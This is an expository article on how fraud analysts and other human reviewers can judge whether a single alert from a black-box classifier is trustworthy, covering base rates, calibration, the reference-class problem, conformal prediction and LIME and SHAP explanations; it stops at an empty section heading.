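# When to trust a single prediction of a black-box model, and how human reviewers judge it

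## How a model's alert reaches a human reviewer

Banks, online shops, hospitals and security teams use machine-learning models to pick out a few suspicious cases from many ordinary ones. Such a model may flag a card payment as fraudulent or a tumour as malignant, and in many organisations a person then decides whether the flag is right. The reviewer usually cannot follow how the model reached its result. They may know that the model is right nine times in ten, or four times in ten, but they cannot tell from either figure whether it is right about the case they are reviewing. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate how reliable a single prediction is, and have tested in experiments whether people make better decisions when they receive such estimates.

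### Scores, thresholds and alerts

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, such as "fraud" and "not fraud". Its inputs are features, which are facts about a case in a form that a computer can process. For a card account, *A Model Explanation System* (Turner, 2016) lists the number of online transactions, the distance the customer travelled for in-person transactions and the number of merchants that are new to the account. Developers train the classifier on past cases with known outcomes. For each new case, it then outputs a model score, a number that indicates how likely the case is to be fraud.

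A case becomes an alert when the model's score for it is above a threshold that someone has chosen. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses a spam filter as an example. With a threshold of 0.5, emails that score 0.51 and 0.99 both go to the spam folder, but with a threshold of 0.95 only the second one does. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed spam, so the right setting depends on which mistake is worse.

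Whether an alert reaches a reviewer also depends on how many reviewers are available. In *Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources*, Hassanzadeh, Dervovic and colleagues (2021) fix the number of events that specialists can inspect and study how much fraud a system can catch within that limit. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) measures workload as alerts per 10,000 transactions and assumes that each alert takes an analyst an hour.

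Fraud detection systems usually approve low-scoring payments, block high-scoring ones and send those in between to an analyst (Deng, 2026, *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*). *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a large online merchant whose system scores transactions from 0 to 1000. It approves every transaction under 500 (82.1% of the total) and rejects those over 617 (3.2%). Analysts review the transactions in between, 15% of which are fraudulent, along with some others that the merchant's own rules pick out. They can approve a transaction, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague, who may contact the customer. The merchant loses the goods and pays the card processor a surcharge if a fraudulent transaction is approved, and may lose the sale, and sometimes the customer, if a legitimate one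 is declined.

Analysts at this merchant therefore mostly see the cases where the score is least decisive. Other organisations send every positive prediction to a person. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019), a study with a major Dutch bank, assumes that analysts inspect every alert and nobody looks at the other cases.

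### Black-box models

A black-box model is one whose users cannot follow how it gets from input to output. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives two possible reasons for this. The model may be too complicated for any human to understand, or a company may keep it secret. The reason makes little difference to a reviewer, who cannot follow the model in either case.

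The merchant's model is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, too many to trace by hand. Newer models are far larger. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that scores card payments at the payments company Ant International. It has about 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Separate parts of it process the past transactions of the user, card and device; the details of the current payment; and the user's links to other users. Another part merges the results into a score. The decision must come within 250 milliseconds of the payment, which leaves no time for a reviewer, so software acts on the score directly and may intervene in up to 0.5% of payments. In a randomised trial on live payments between June and October 2026, losses as a share of payment value were 37.88% lower than under an older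 model built from decision trees. *PRAGMA* (2026) presents a comparable model from the financial company Revolut that uses customers' event histories for fraud detection, credit scoring and product recommendation.

Rudin doubts that such complexity is usually necessary, arguing that a simple model that a person can read often performs about as well as a complicated one when the data are structured tables of meaningful features. The main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors but is no more accurate than a three-rule model based only on age and past crimes.

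The Ant International results are only partly relevant here, because Han and colleagues compared their model with other complex ones. Their trial doesn't show how well a short list of rules would have done. The model did depend heavily on transaction histories. Without them, average precision, a summary of how well the model ranks risky payments above safe ones, fell from 3.89% to 1.06%, a bigger drop than for any other input. Rudin has tidy tables in mind, not raw histories like these. In payment fraud, at least, reviewers will probably keep encountering models they cannot interpret.

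### An example queue

Suppose that a model scores 10,000 card transactions, of which 100 are fraudulent. It raises 200 alerts, and 80 of them are right.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 true positives | 120 false positives | 200 |
| No alert | 20 false negatives | 9,780 true negatives | 9,800 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

An alert is a true positive if it is right and a false positive if it is wrong. The base rate is the share of all cases that are positive, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of alerts that are right, here 80 of 200, or 40%. Recall is the share of fraud cases that the model catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate transactions that the model flags, here 120 of 9,900, or about 1.2%.

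The model is very useful even though three in five of its alerts are wrong. Of the 200 alerts, 80 are frauds (40%), whereas an analyst who picked 200 transactions at random would expect to find two (1%). Among transactions without an alert, about 0.2% are frauds.

Most alerts are wrong because honest transactions outnumber fraudulent ones 99 to 1, so that even a small slice of the honest ones is larger than most of the fraud. The relation is exact:

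precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

In the example, precision is 0.008 ÷ (0.008 + 0.012), or 40%. Precision falls if the base rate falls while the other two rates stay the same.

Real base rates can be much lower than 1%. Of about 111.05 billion payments made in 2024 with cards issued in the European Economic Area, 17.06 million, or 0.015%, were fraudulent, according to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*. At that base rate, a million payments would include 150 frauds. The example model would catch 120 of them and raise about 12,100 false alarms, so only about one alert in a hundred would be correct. To return to 40% precision with the same recall, its false positive rate would have to fall by a factor of 67. Teams can also raise the base rate before human review by letting the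 system clear payments that are almost certainly legitimate. This is why the merchant's review band contains 15% fraud.

The same arithmetic is a reason to be careful with precision figures from benchmarks. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) reports 50% precision in a test on synthetic data, for a model that caught 60% of suspicious accounts and flagged 15% of harmless ones. A fifth of the accounts in that test were suspicious; if only 1% had been, the model's precision would have been below 4%. The paper also cites industry estimates that more than 95% of current alerts for money laundering and market abuse are false positives, though these alerts come mostly from hand-written rules rather than trained classifiers.

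The example also assumes higher recall than the models achieved in the Ant International trial. In the trial's first stage, when the models scored payments without intervening, the top 0.5% of the new model's scores contained 29.79% of the payments that later proved bad, compared with 7.39% for the older model.

### Accuracy and calibration

The most familiar measure of a model is its accuracy, the share of all its classifications that are correct. In the example queue, that is 80 true positives plus 9,780 true negatives out of 10,000, or 98.6%. A model that never raised an alert would score 99%. Google warns against using accuracy for rare classes for this reason. In its medical example, a classifier that classifies 100 tumours and finds only one of the nine malignant ones still has an accuracy of 91%, the same as if it had called every tumour benign.

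A further difficulty for the reviewer is that accuracy includes 9,800 transactions the reviewer never sees, nearly all of which the model got right. Of the model's 140 mistakes, 120 are among the 200 transactions in the reviewer's queue.

Precision describes the queue as a whole, so it gives every alert the same 40% chance of being fraud. A reviewer who had only that number and wanted to be right as often as possible would dismiss all 200 alerts. They would be right 120 times but let through all 80 frauds that the model had flagged. To do better, the reviewer needs information that differs from one alert to the next.

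The model score is the obvious candidate. A reviewer can take it at face value only to the extent that the model is calibrated, meaning that its scores match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the cases it scores at 0.8 are positive. Weerts and colleagues point out that raw scores are often poorly calibrated. On the merchant's scale, only 15% of the transactions scored between 500 and 617 are fraudulent, so an analyst who read a score of 550 out of 1000 as a 55% chance of fraud would greatly overestimate the risk.

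Good calibration would not be enough either. A model that gave each of the 200 alerts a score of exactly 0.40 would be perfectly calibrated on this queue, but its scores would not separate the 80 from the 120. Weerts and colleagues similarly point out that fraud models are far from perfect, and that even a calibrated score can be inaccurate for a given alert.

All of these figures also depend on knowing which transactions were fraudulent, and nobody knows that on the day of the alert. Deng notes that outcomes become known later, through investigations, customer disputes and chargebacks (payments that the card issuer reverses), and that the decision on a transaction affects which outcomes ever become known. A payment that the bank blocks cannot lead to a chargeback, and the 20 missed frauds may be discovered only when customers complain. In practice, a team therefore estimates its precision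 from older and incomplete records.

### Other settings

Computer security has the same structure on a larger scale. According to *Carbon Filter* (2024), the sensors on customers' machines can generate tens of millions of alerts a day, very few of them from real attacks. The alerts that remain after a system has filtered them can still be mostly correct. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports that customers in 208 organisations graded 1,088 alerts and judged 80.1% of them correct. Many of the rest came from administrators whose legitimate work looked like the steps of an attack, and some of the grades were ambiguous.

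In medicine, the reviewer is a physician. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which five anaesthesiologists used a model's output and the records of past operations to judge whether a patient was at risk of hypoxaemia, a shortage of oxygen in the blood. Turner adds the examples of credit risk and spam. Courts are another example, and they show why the reviewer's own knowledge matters. The COMPAS tool does not consider how serious the current crime is, so a judge has to decide how much that should change the assessment without seeing how the tool weighs the other facts.

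### What the reviewer has to go on

Turner observes that an opaque alert leaves analysts unsure how to proceed, and that they often insist on knowing why it appeared. Depending on the system, a reviewer may have some or all of the following:

- The case data are the facts of the transaction itself, which at the merchant include the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the buyer's device and location, and the history of the card or account.
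- The model score shows how strongly the model leans towards fraud, on a scale that may or may not match real frequencies.
- A feature explanation, or feature attribution, gives each input feature a share of the credit for the score; in tests with the merchant's analysts, the screen listed the six features with the largest shares, in red if they pushed the score towards fraud and in green if they pushed it away.
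- Similar past cases are earlier transactions with known outcomes, which Weerts and colleagues draw as points on a map around the current alert, with colours for those that were fraud and those that were not.
- A reliability score is a number, computed separately from the model's own score, that estimates how far the reviewer can rely on this one prediction.

Weerts and colleagues put the score, the feature explanation and the map of past cases on a single screen for analysts at the Dutch bank. The score and explanation come entirely from the model, so if the score for a payment is wrong, a faithful explanation of it will reflect the same mistake. The map, however, draws on the record of how similar transactions turned out.

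## What it means for one prediction to be trustworthy

A map of past cases can give a reviewer evidence about an alert, but its value depends on what makes a prediction trustworthy. Researchers have proposed several definitions of trustworthiness, and an alert that meets one sometimes fails another.

### Agreement with the best possible prediction

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, define a prediction as trustworthy if the Bayes-optimal classifier would have made it too. This ideal classifier always picks the most probable class given the inputs x, which is the class ℓ with the largest true probability P(y = ℓ | x). No other predictor that uses the same inputs makes fewer mistakes on average. Weerts and colleagues adopt the idea under the name "local trustworthiness".

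Suppose a model flags two payments as fraud. Of all payments with the same inputs as the first, 70% are fraudulent; for the second, the figure is 30%. The Bayes-optimal classifier would flag only the first, so only that alert is trustworthy. But a reviewer who accepted 100 alerts like the first and dismissed 100 like the second would still, on average, block 30 honest payments and let 30 frauds through, and no reviewer could do better with the same inputs.

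Both groups of researchers accept that a trustworthy prediction can be wrong. Weerts and colleagues note that even the Bayes-optimal classifier errs where outcomes are noisy, so they treat trustworthiness as an estimate of how reasonable a prediction is. Jiang and colleagues likewise say their theorem is about detecting unreasonable decisions, which are not the same as wrong ones.

Weerts and colleagues give two versions of the definition. The graded version is the difference between the Bayes-optimal classifier's confidence and the model's yes-or-no prediction. If fraud counts as 1, the difference is 0.3 for the 0.7 alert and 0.7 for the 0.3 alert. The other version counts a prediction as trustworthy whenever the two classifiers agree. Under that version, alerts with true chances of 0.51 and 0.99 are equally trustworthy, although nearly half of the alerts at 0.51 are wrong. Alerts at 0.51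 and 0.49 get opposite verdicts. The graded version is more useful to someone deciding which alerts to examine closely.

The definition's yes-or-no wording also works poorly for an ordinary review queue. If every alert in the example queue had a true chance of exactly 0.4, all 200 would count as untrustworthy, even though the queue would be well worth reviewing.

### When the two kinds of error have different costs

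The trouble comes from the cut-off of one half. Picking the most probable class keeps the number of errors as low as possible, which is the right aim only if both kinds of error cost the same. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule: choose the action with the lowest expected cost, even if that means acting as though the less probable class were true. It can be rational, for example, to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. If correct decisions cost nothing, the rule reduces to a cut-off on the probability of fraud:

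cut-off = cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

If a missed fraud costs nine times as much as a wrongly blocked payment, the cut-off for blocking is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 0.1. Blocking a payment with a 0.3 probability of fraud then has an expected cost of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 for approving it, so the fraud alert is reasonable. Standard software does not make this adjustment by default. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a documentation page for the widely used programming library scikit-learn, gives the default cut-off as 0.5 and describes it as most likely not the best one for the task.

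Costs can also differ between payments. In Elkan's illustration, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment, because this may prevent further fraud, and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, because this annoys the customer. If the bank approves the payment, it loses the whole amount if the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% of it if legitimate. Refusing is then the better choice when the chance of fraud is above about 40% for a $10 payment, 15% for $100 and 4% for $1,000. A 30% chance of fraud therefore justifies refusing the $100 payment but not the $10 one.

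The definition still works if we replace "the most probable class" with "the action with the lowest expected cost", but whether an alert is trustworthy then depends on what it is used for. Sending a payment to an analyst takes some of the analyst's time, while blocking it may lose a sale, so the same alert can justify reviewing a payment without justifying blocking it.

### What the reviewer knows and the model does not

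The best possible prediction also depends on which inputs are available. Suppose an analyst phones the customers behind many alerts that the model scored at 0.3. A quarter of them deny making the payment, and 90% of those payments are fraudulent. The rest confirm it, and 10% of those payments are fraudulent. The overall fraud rate is still 30%, so 0.3 remains the best prediction from the model's inputs, but the analyst, who knows each customer's answer, can make a better prediction of 0.9 or 0.1 for each payment.

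Even in games of chance, the best prediction depends on the tools the predictor has. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) recounts that Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette outcomes better than chance and used it in casinos in the 1960s. Gamblers without the device could do no better than assign equal odds to every pocket.

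So an analyst who overrules a trustworthy alert is not necessarily making a mistake, because they may know more than the model. Weerts and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can build the Bayes-optimal classifier for real data, so the definition can't be checked directly. They instead measured whether their display was useful for processing alerts.

### The chance that the prediction is correct

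A simpler proposal equates a prediction's trustworthiness with its probability of being correct. The 0.7 alert then scores 0.7 and the 0.3 alert scores 0.3, with no cut-off. The consequences of an error matter only when someone decides what to do. This probability is closer to what a reviewer wants to know, but the reviewer needs a way to estimate it.

A calibrated model score looks like the natural source. Calibration is a property of averages, however, and an average can hide large differences. Suppose that a model gives 400 alerts a score of 0.8, and that they fall into two groups that the score does not distinguish:

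| | Alerts | Frauds | Share that are fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar pattern | 300 | 285 | 95% |
| Unusual pattern | 100 | 35 | 35% |
| All alerts scored 0.8 | 400 | 320 | 80% |

The score is perfectly calibrated, but it is not the right probability for any of the 400 alerts. A reviewer who accepted every alert with an unusual pattern because of its high score would be wrong 65% of the time.

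The bank can be misled too, even if it cares only about totals. Höltgen points out that calibration lets us predict how many events in a set will occur but not which ones, and shows that we can predict total gains and losses if calibration holds separately among cases with the same stakes. Suppose the 300 familiar alerts are for $50 each and the 100 unusual ones are for $1,000 each. Multiplying every amount by 0.8 gives an expected loss of $92,000 from approving them all, but the actual loss would be $49,250.

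Checking calibration within groups is an obvious but incomplete remedy. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes a common claim in debates about fair algorithms, that scores calibrated within each group "mean the same thing" for members of different groups. Hu objects that every person belongs to many groups at once. A score may be calibrated for each sex and for each age band and still be badly miscalibrated for young women. Only a perfect predictor can be calibrated in every group, because the cases that any other predictor gets wrong form a group in which its scores are miscalibrated.

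A reviewer can't use that last group, because nobody can assemble it until the outcomes are known. Calibrated scores therefore still have some value despite Hu's argument. But a bank that has checked its scores by country and by card type hasn't established what a score of 0.8 means for the particular payment an analyst is reviewing.

### The reference-class problem

If a case belongs to several groups and they yield different probabilities, someone has to choose which group to use. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, where a reference class is the group of cases used to calculate a probability. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) define it as arising when a case belongs to two overlapping groups, neither of which contains the other, and the outcome is more common in one than in the other.

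They illustrate it with a rodeo. Of 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. Ten of those present were Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The chance that Alfred did not pay is 99% judging by the whole crowd, 10% judging by the Scouts and 33% judging by the Canadians. (Taken as exact counts, the numbers happen to settle the matter: nine Scouts and two Canadians fit into ten payers only if one payer was both, and that must be Alfred. Taken as rates estimated from past events, which is what a reviewer would have, they settle nothing.)

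The same problem arises with a fraud alert. Perhaps 70% of past alerts involving a new device were fraud, compared with 20% of past alerts at the same merchant, and almost no past alerts involved both. If the reviewer accepts only past cases that match in every respect, there are none to use, and loosening the match means choosing which differences to ignore. Roth and Tolbert add that training a model does not avoid the problem, because it amounts to finding groups of similar cases automatically.

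In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that redefining probability does not help either. Accounts based on logic, physical tendencies or degrees of belief have their own versions of the problem, though people often think it affects only those who equate probability with frequency. The problem has practical effects in medicine. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, reviews evidence that valid methods can assign very different risks to the same patient, and concludes that there is no unique way to distribute risk among the members of a population.

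Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, call individual probabilities "fundamentally unknowable". They imagine two worlds. In one, the chance of rain is 50% every day. In the other, half of all days were picked at random in advance, and it is certain to rain on those days and certain not to on the rest. Since each day happens only once, weather records from the two worlds look alike. Likewise, when the details of a payment never recur exactly, we cannot tell from past outcomes whether each of 100 alerts had a 30% chance of being fraud or whether 30 were certain to be fraud and 70 certain to be honest.

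Data can still show that some predictions are wrong. Suppose two models disagree about a large set of alerts, one giving them an average chance of fraud of 0.7 and the other 0.3. Roth and colleagues would check how many of those alerts turned out to be fraud. If 65% did, the second model's predictions were too low on that set, and raising them there until their average matches the outcomes makes the model more accurate. The procedure then repeats on the next large set where the models differ. Each round improves at least one model, so the process soon ends, with models that nearly agree on almost every case.

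Roth and colleagues emphasise that the process can stop with the models in agreement but still far from right. Even if the models agree to within one percentage point for 99% of individuals, someone in the other 1% has little reason to feel reassured. The proposal for such people is to spend more on their cases, for example by sending them to a panel of experts, which is affordable because there are few of them. For a fraud team, this suggests that an alert on which two equally accurate models disagree is a good candidate for careful review.

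Höltgen denies that the reference-class problem is a problem. On this view, every probability comes from a prediction method, which is a choice of facts to consider plus a rule for turning them into a number. Angelina Jolie's doctors told her that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably based on data from women with the same gene mutation. Höltgen accepts calling this her own risk, as long as we remember that a different method could have produced another number. Höltgen argues that people should pick a method that is calibrated on the sets of cases they care about, and should judge policies rather than single decisions.

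This works well for a bank, which makes the same kind of decision thousands of times. It works less well for a patient, and Höltgen concedes that calibration is too much to hope for when someone faces only a few serious choices. Even at the bank, the earlier problem remains in practical form, because an analyst who wants to compare an alert with past ones must still decide which past ones to use.

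### Why no method can guarantee every case

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee that a reviewer could perhaps use in place of the exact probability. In a common version, developers set aside some past cases, measure how far the model's predictions missed the true values, and put a margin around each new prediction that would have covered, say, 95% of those misses. As long as new cases come from the same source as the old ones, the resulting ranges contain the true value at least 95% of the time, for any model and any distribution of the data.

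The 95% is again an average. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) describe a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients. A patient would like a 95% guarantee for people exactly like them.

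Earlier researchers had proved that no useful method can guarantee reliable ranges for every individual patient without assumptions about the data. If the inputs vary continuously, so that no two patients match exactly, a method with this guarantee must give ranges that are infinitely long on average. However many similar patients a study includes, its data cannot rule out an abrupt change in outcomes at one patient's exact combination of age, history and symptoms.

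Barber and colleagues considered a compromise that guarantees 95% coverage for every possible group containing at least 10% of patients. A crude way to achieve this is to require 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the failures, 0.5% of patients, fell within one group of that size, they would make up only 5% of it. Requiring such high coverage makes the ranges much wider, but Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better.

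A method can offer weaker guarantees, such as 95% coverage within groups chosen in advance (men under 25, for example) or among patients within some distance of a given patient, provided that the number of features is small compared with the number of past cases. These groups cannot be arbitrarily small. In *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026), the bound on the gap between target and actual coverage is inversely proportional to the group's share of all cases, so it is 100 times as loose for a group containing 1% of cases as for the whole population. *Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information* (2026) also offers guarantees for subgroups chosen in advance, with a parameter that limits how narrow they can be. However, *Conditional Predictive Inference for General Structured Data with Group Symmetries* (2026) notes that clinical decisions often call for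 validity at the level of the individual or a small cluster.

A fraud alert is either right or wrong, whereas blood pressure is a quantity, so a reviewer would want a range for the probability of fraud, such as "between 25% and 35%". *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) shows that such ranges are no easier to guarantee. Suppose every payment in some population has a 30% chance of being fraud, and a method must give ranges that contain the true chance 95% of the time, whatever the population is like. Barber's formula implies that the ranges must cover, on average, at least 92% of the scale from 0 to 1, however many past payments the method is given. The result applies if no exact combination of inputs recurs, and it holds even though the 95% is only an average over payments.

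These theorems apply only to methods that assume nothing about how probabilities vary, so they do not rule out useful estimates for single cases. Barber notes that classical nearest-neighbour methods have guarantees if the chance of fraud changes gradually between similar payments. A reviewer who judges an alert by its neighbours relies on that assumption. The assumption is often sensible, but it can fail where a small change in the inputs goes with a large change in risk.

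### Predictions as justified beliefs

Two alerts can have the same estimated chance of being right, based on very different evidence. One estimate of 70% may rest on a thousand similar payments, and another on a guess about a kind of payment the model has never seen. Neither of the definitions so far accounts for this difference.

*Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning* (Virani, Iyer and Yang, 2020) uses the theory of knowledge to define when a single prediction is reliable. On a classical account, a person knows something if it is true, they believe it and they are justified in believing it. Virani and colleagues treat a model's prediction as a belief and drop the truth condition as impractical, which leaves justification. They argue that the justification has to come from training examples near the individual case, because a high average accuracy doesn't show whether the model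 is reliable there.

Their method collects the training examples within a set distance of the new case, measured on the raw inputs, on the internal values that a neural network computes from them, or on both. It then gives the prediction one of three labels:

- "I know" means that all the nearby examples belong to the predicted class.
- "I may know" means that some belong to the predicted class and some to another.
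- "I don't know" means that there are no nearby examples, or that none of them belongs to the predicted class.

The labels depend heavily on the chosen distance. If it is very small, no case has neighbours, so every prediction gets "I don't know". If it is very large, every neighbourhood contains examples of every class, so every prediction gets "I may know".

For fraud alerts the scheme is rather coarse. The 0.7 alert and the 0.3 alert would probably both have frauds and honest payments among their neighbours, so both would get "I may know", although one is more than twice as likely to be right. "I don't know" covers both an alert unlike anything in the records and an alert whose neighbours were all honest payments, and a reviewer would want to treat these two cases differently. A prediction labelled "I know" can still be false, as can one that agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier.

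The account does add a distinction between missing evidence and mixed evidence as reasons for doubt. *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions* (Shahbazi and Asudeh, 2022) distinguishes them more clearly, with one component for how poorly the data represent a case and another for how mixed the outcomes of similar cases are. In the paper's example, a judge deciding on bail could cite a lack of comparable cases as a reason to set aside a risk prediction. A probability of being correct is therefore more informative if the reviewer also knows how many similar cases it is based on.

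### Trust and trustworthiness

These definitions all describe the prediction and its relation to the data, and none mentions the person who reads it. In a public review for the machine-learning conference NIPS, a reviewer of Jiang and colleagues' *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (2018) objected to the paper's title and central term for this reason. The reviewer cited John Lee and Katrina See's definition from research on automation, which describes trust as an attitude, someone's expectation that an agent will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. The paper's "trust score" compares a case's distances to past examples of different classes and involves no such person.

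The reviewer also complained that the paper did not explain how trust differs from confidence or how to interpret the score. The score can take values in any range, and a score in the 90th percentile does not mean a 90% chance of being right. The reviewer ended by cautioning against calling the score "trust".

The objection to the word is correct, but it does not affect the mathematics. Jiang and colleagues try to estimate trustworthiness, a property that a prediction has whether or not anyone looks at it. Trust is a reviewer's attitude towards the prediction. Confidence, in most of this literature, is the model's own score.

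The model's score, the analyst's trust and the actual rate of fraud can differ. An analyst who has just dismissed ten false alarms may distrust an alert scored 0.7, and a persuasive explanation may lead the same analyst to trust one scored 0.3. Neither reaction changes how many such payments are fraudulent. Asking people how much they trust a model, or recording how often they follow it, therefore measures their attitudes or behavior. To find out whether an aid helps, researchers also need to know which predictions were right, because more trust is an improvement only if it goes to trustworthy predictions.

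## What feature explanations tell a reviewer about an alert

Many systems show reviewers the model's score with a feature attribution, which identifies the facts that raised or lowered the score. This is meant to help reviewers judge whether a payment's high score is justified. LIME and SHAP are two of the most widely used attribution methods, and researchers have tested both methods with students and professional fraud analysts.

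### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It relies on the idea that even a complicated model may behave simply near a single case, much as a short stretch of a curve is almost straight. To explain the score of one payment, LIME takes four steps:

1. It makes thousands of altered copies of the payment by replacing some of the feature values.
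2. It runs the model on every copy and records the scores.
3. It gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance d from the original payment, according to the formula exp(−d² ÷ σ²), where σ sets the size of the neighbourhood.
4. It fits a simple linear formula to the weighted scores, using only a handful of features.

The coefficients of that formula are the explanation. If replacing a new device with a familiar one lowers the score by about 0.3 among the nearby copies, "new device" gets a coefficient of about +0.3.

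Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models that used at most ten features for any prediction, so they knew which features it should list. LIME's lists contained more than 90% of those features. The linear formula can still fit badly if the score changes abruptly near the case. A second run on the same payment can also give different coefficients, because the copies are random.

### How SHAP works

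*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). SHAP uses Lloyd Shapley's formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It treats the features as the team and divides among them the difference between the model's score for this case and its average score.

Suppose a model uses only two features, the amount and the country, and its average score is 0.20. It gives one payment a score of 0.90. If only the amount is known, the expected score is 0.50, and if only the country is known, it is 0.30. SHAP adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each one makes:

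| Order | Change from the amount | Change from the country |
|---|---|---|
| Amount first | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 |
| Country first | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The two contributions add up to 0.70, the gap between 0.20 and 0.90. Alone, the amount adds 0.30 and the country adds 0.10. The other 0.30 appears only when both are present, and SHAP splits it equally between them. A reviewer who sees bars of 0.45 and 0.25 therefore can't tell that much of the score comes from the combination, such as a large payment from a country where this customer's payments are usually small.

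For n features, the contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known. With 100 features there are about 10³⁰ such sets, so software usually estimates the result from a sample of them. For models built from decision trees, a faster version called TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees.

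Lundberg and Lee proved that only the Shapley formula meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the score, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature matters at least as much in every combination. They also showed that LIME's procedure yields the same values if its weights follow a particular formula, which its usual weights do not.

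*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof takes v as given, so someone has to decide what "only the amount is known" means. They could keep this payment's amount and fill in countries either from all past payments or only from payments of a similar amount. If large payments mostly come from risky countries, the second option might raise the expected score for the amount alone from 0.50 to 0.70. The contributions would then become 0.55 and 0.15, even though the payment, model and score are the same. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight versions of SHAP that differ only in this choice.

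### Judging an alert by its reasons

Ribeiro and colleagues use a model that predicts flu to show what an attribution is for. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare this list with what they know about flu and decide whether to accept the prediction.

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) applies the same reasoning to alerts. If a feature contributes heavily to the score for no sensible reason, the reviewer has grounds to doubt the alert. If the contributions make sense, the reviewer may decide faster. The explanation may also draw attention to a fact the reviewer would have missed.

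This plausibility check can work well for judging a whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which only the wolves stood in snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, eight of them correct. Ten students trusted the classifier at first, but only three did after they saw LIME explanations highlighting the snow. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

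But a student who rejected all ten predictions because snow is a bad reason would have been wrong eight times, since a model can make a correct prediction for an unsound reason. A model can also make a wrong prediction for a sound reason. For example, an image classifier labelled an acoustic guitar as electric because of its fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues say this explanation increases trust despite the wrong label, because it shows that the classifier is not behaving unreasonably.

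"Why Should I Trust You?" tested whether explanations help simulated users decide which single predictions to trust. It marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. The simulated users identified untrustworthy predictions better with LIME than with three other explanation methods. The test did not measure whether they could identify wrong predictions.

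An attribution explains the model's score, and its calculation doesn't use the case's outcome. Two payments with identical inputs get the same score and, apart from sampling noise, the same attribution, even if one is fraudulent and the other is legitimate. An attribution can therefore help a reviewer tell right alerts from wrong ones only if the reviewer adds other information, such as knowledge of the customer or of how fraud works.

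How much the check helps depends on how much more often implausible reasons accompany false alarms than frauds. In the example queue of 80 frauds and 120 false alarms, suppose an analyst finds the reasons implausible for 16 of the frauds and 60 of the false alarms. Then 21% of the alerts with implausible reasons are fraud, compared with 52% of the others, so the check is useful. If the analyst instead finds the reasons implausible for 20 of the frauds and 30 of the false alarms, both groups are 40% fraud and the check does not help.

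Fraud detection may often be closer to the second situation, because many false alarms are honest payments that resemble fraud. A customer on holiday who uses a new phone to pay for an expensive camera may get a high score because of the country, the amount and the device. All three are plausible reasons for an alert, even though the payment is honest.

### Different methods, different reasons

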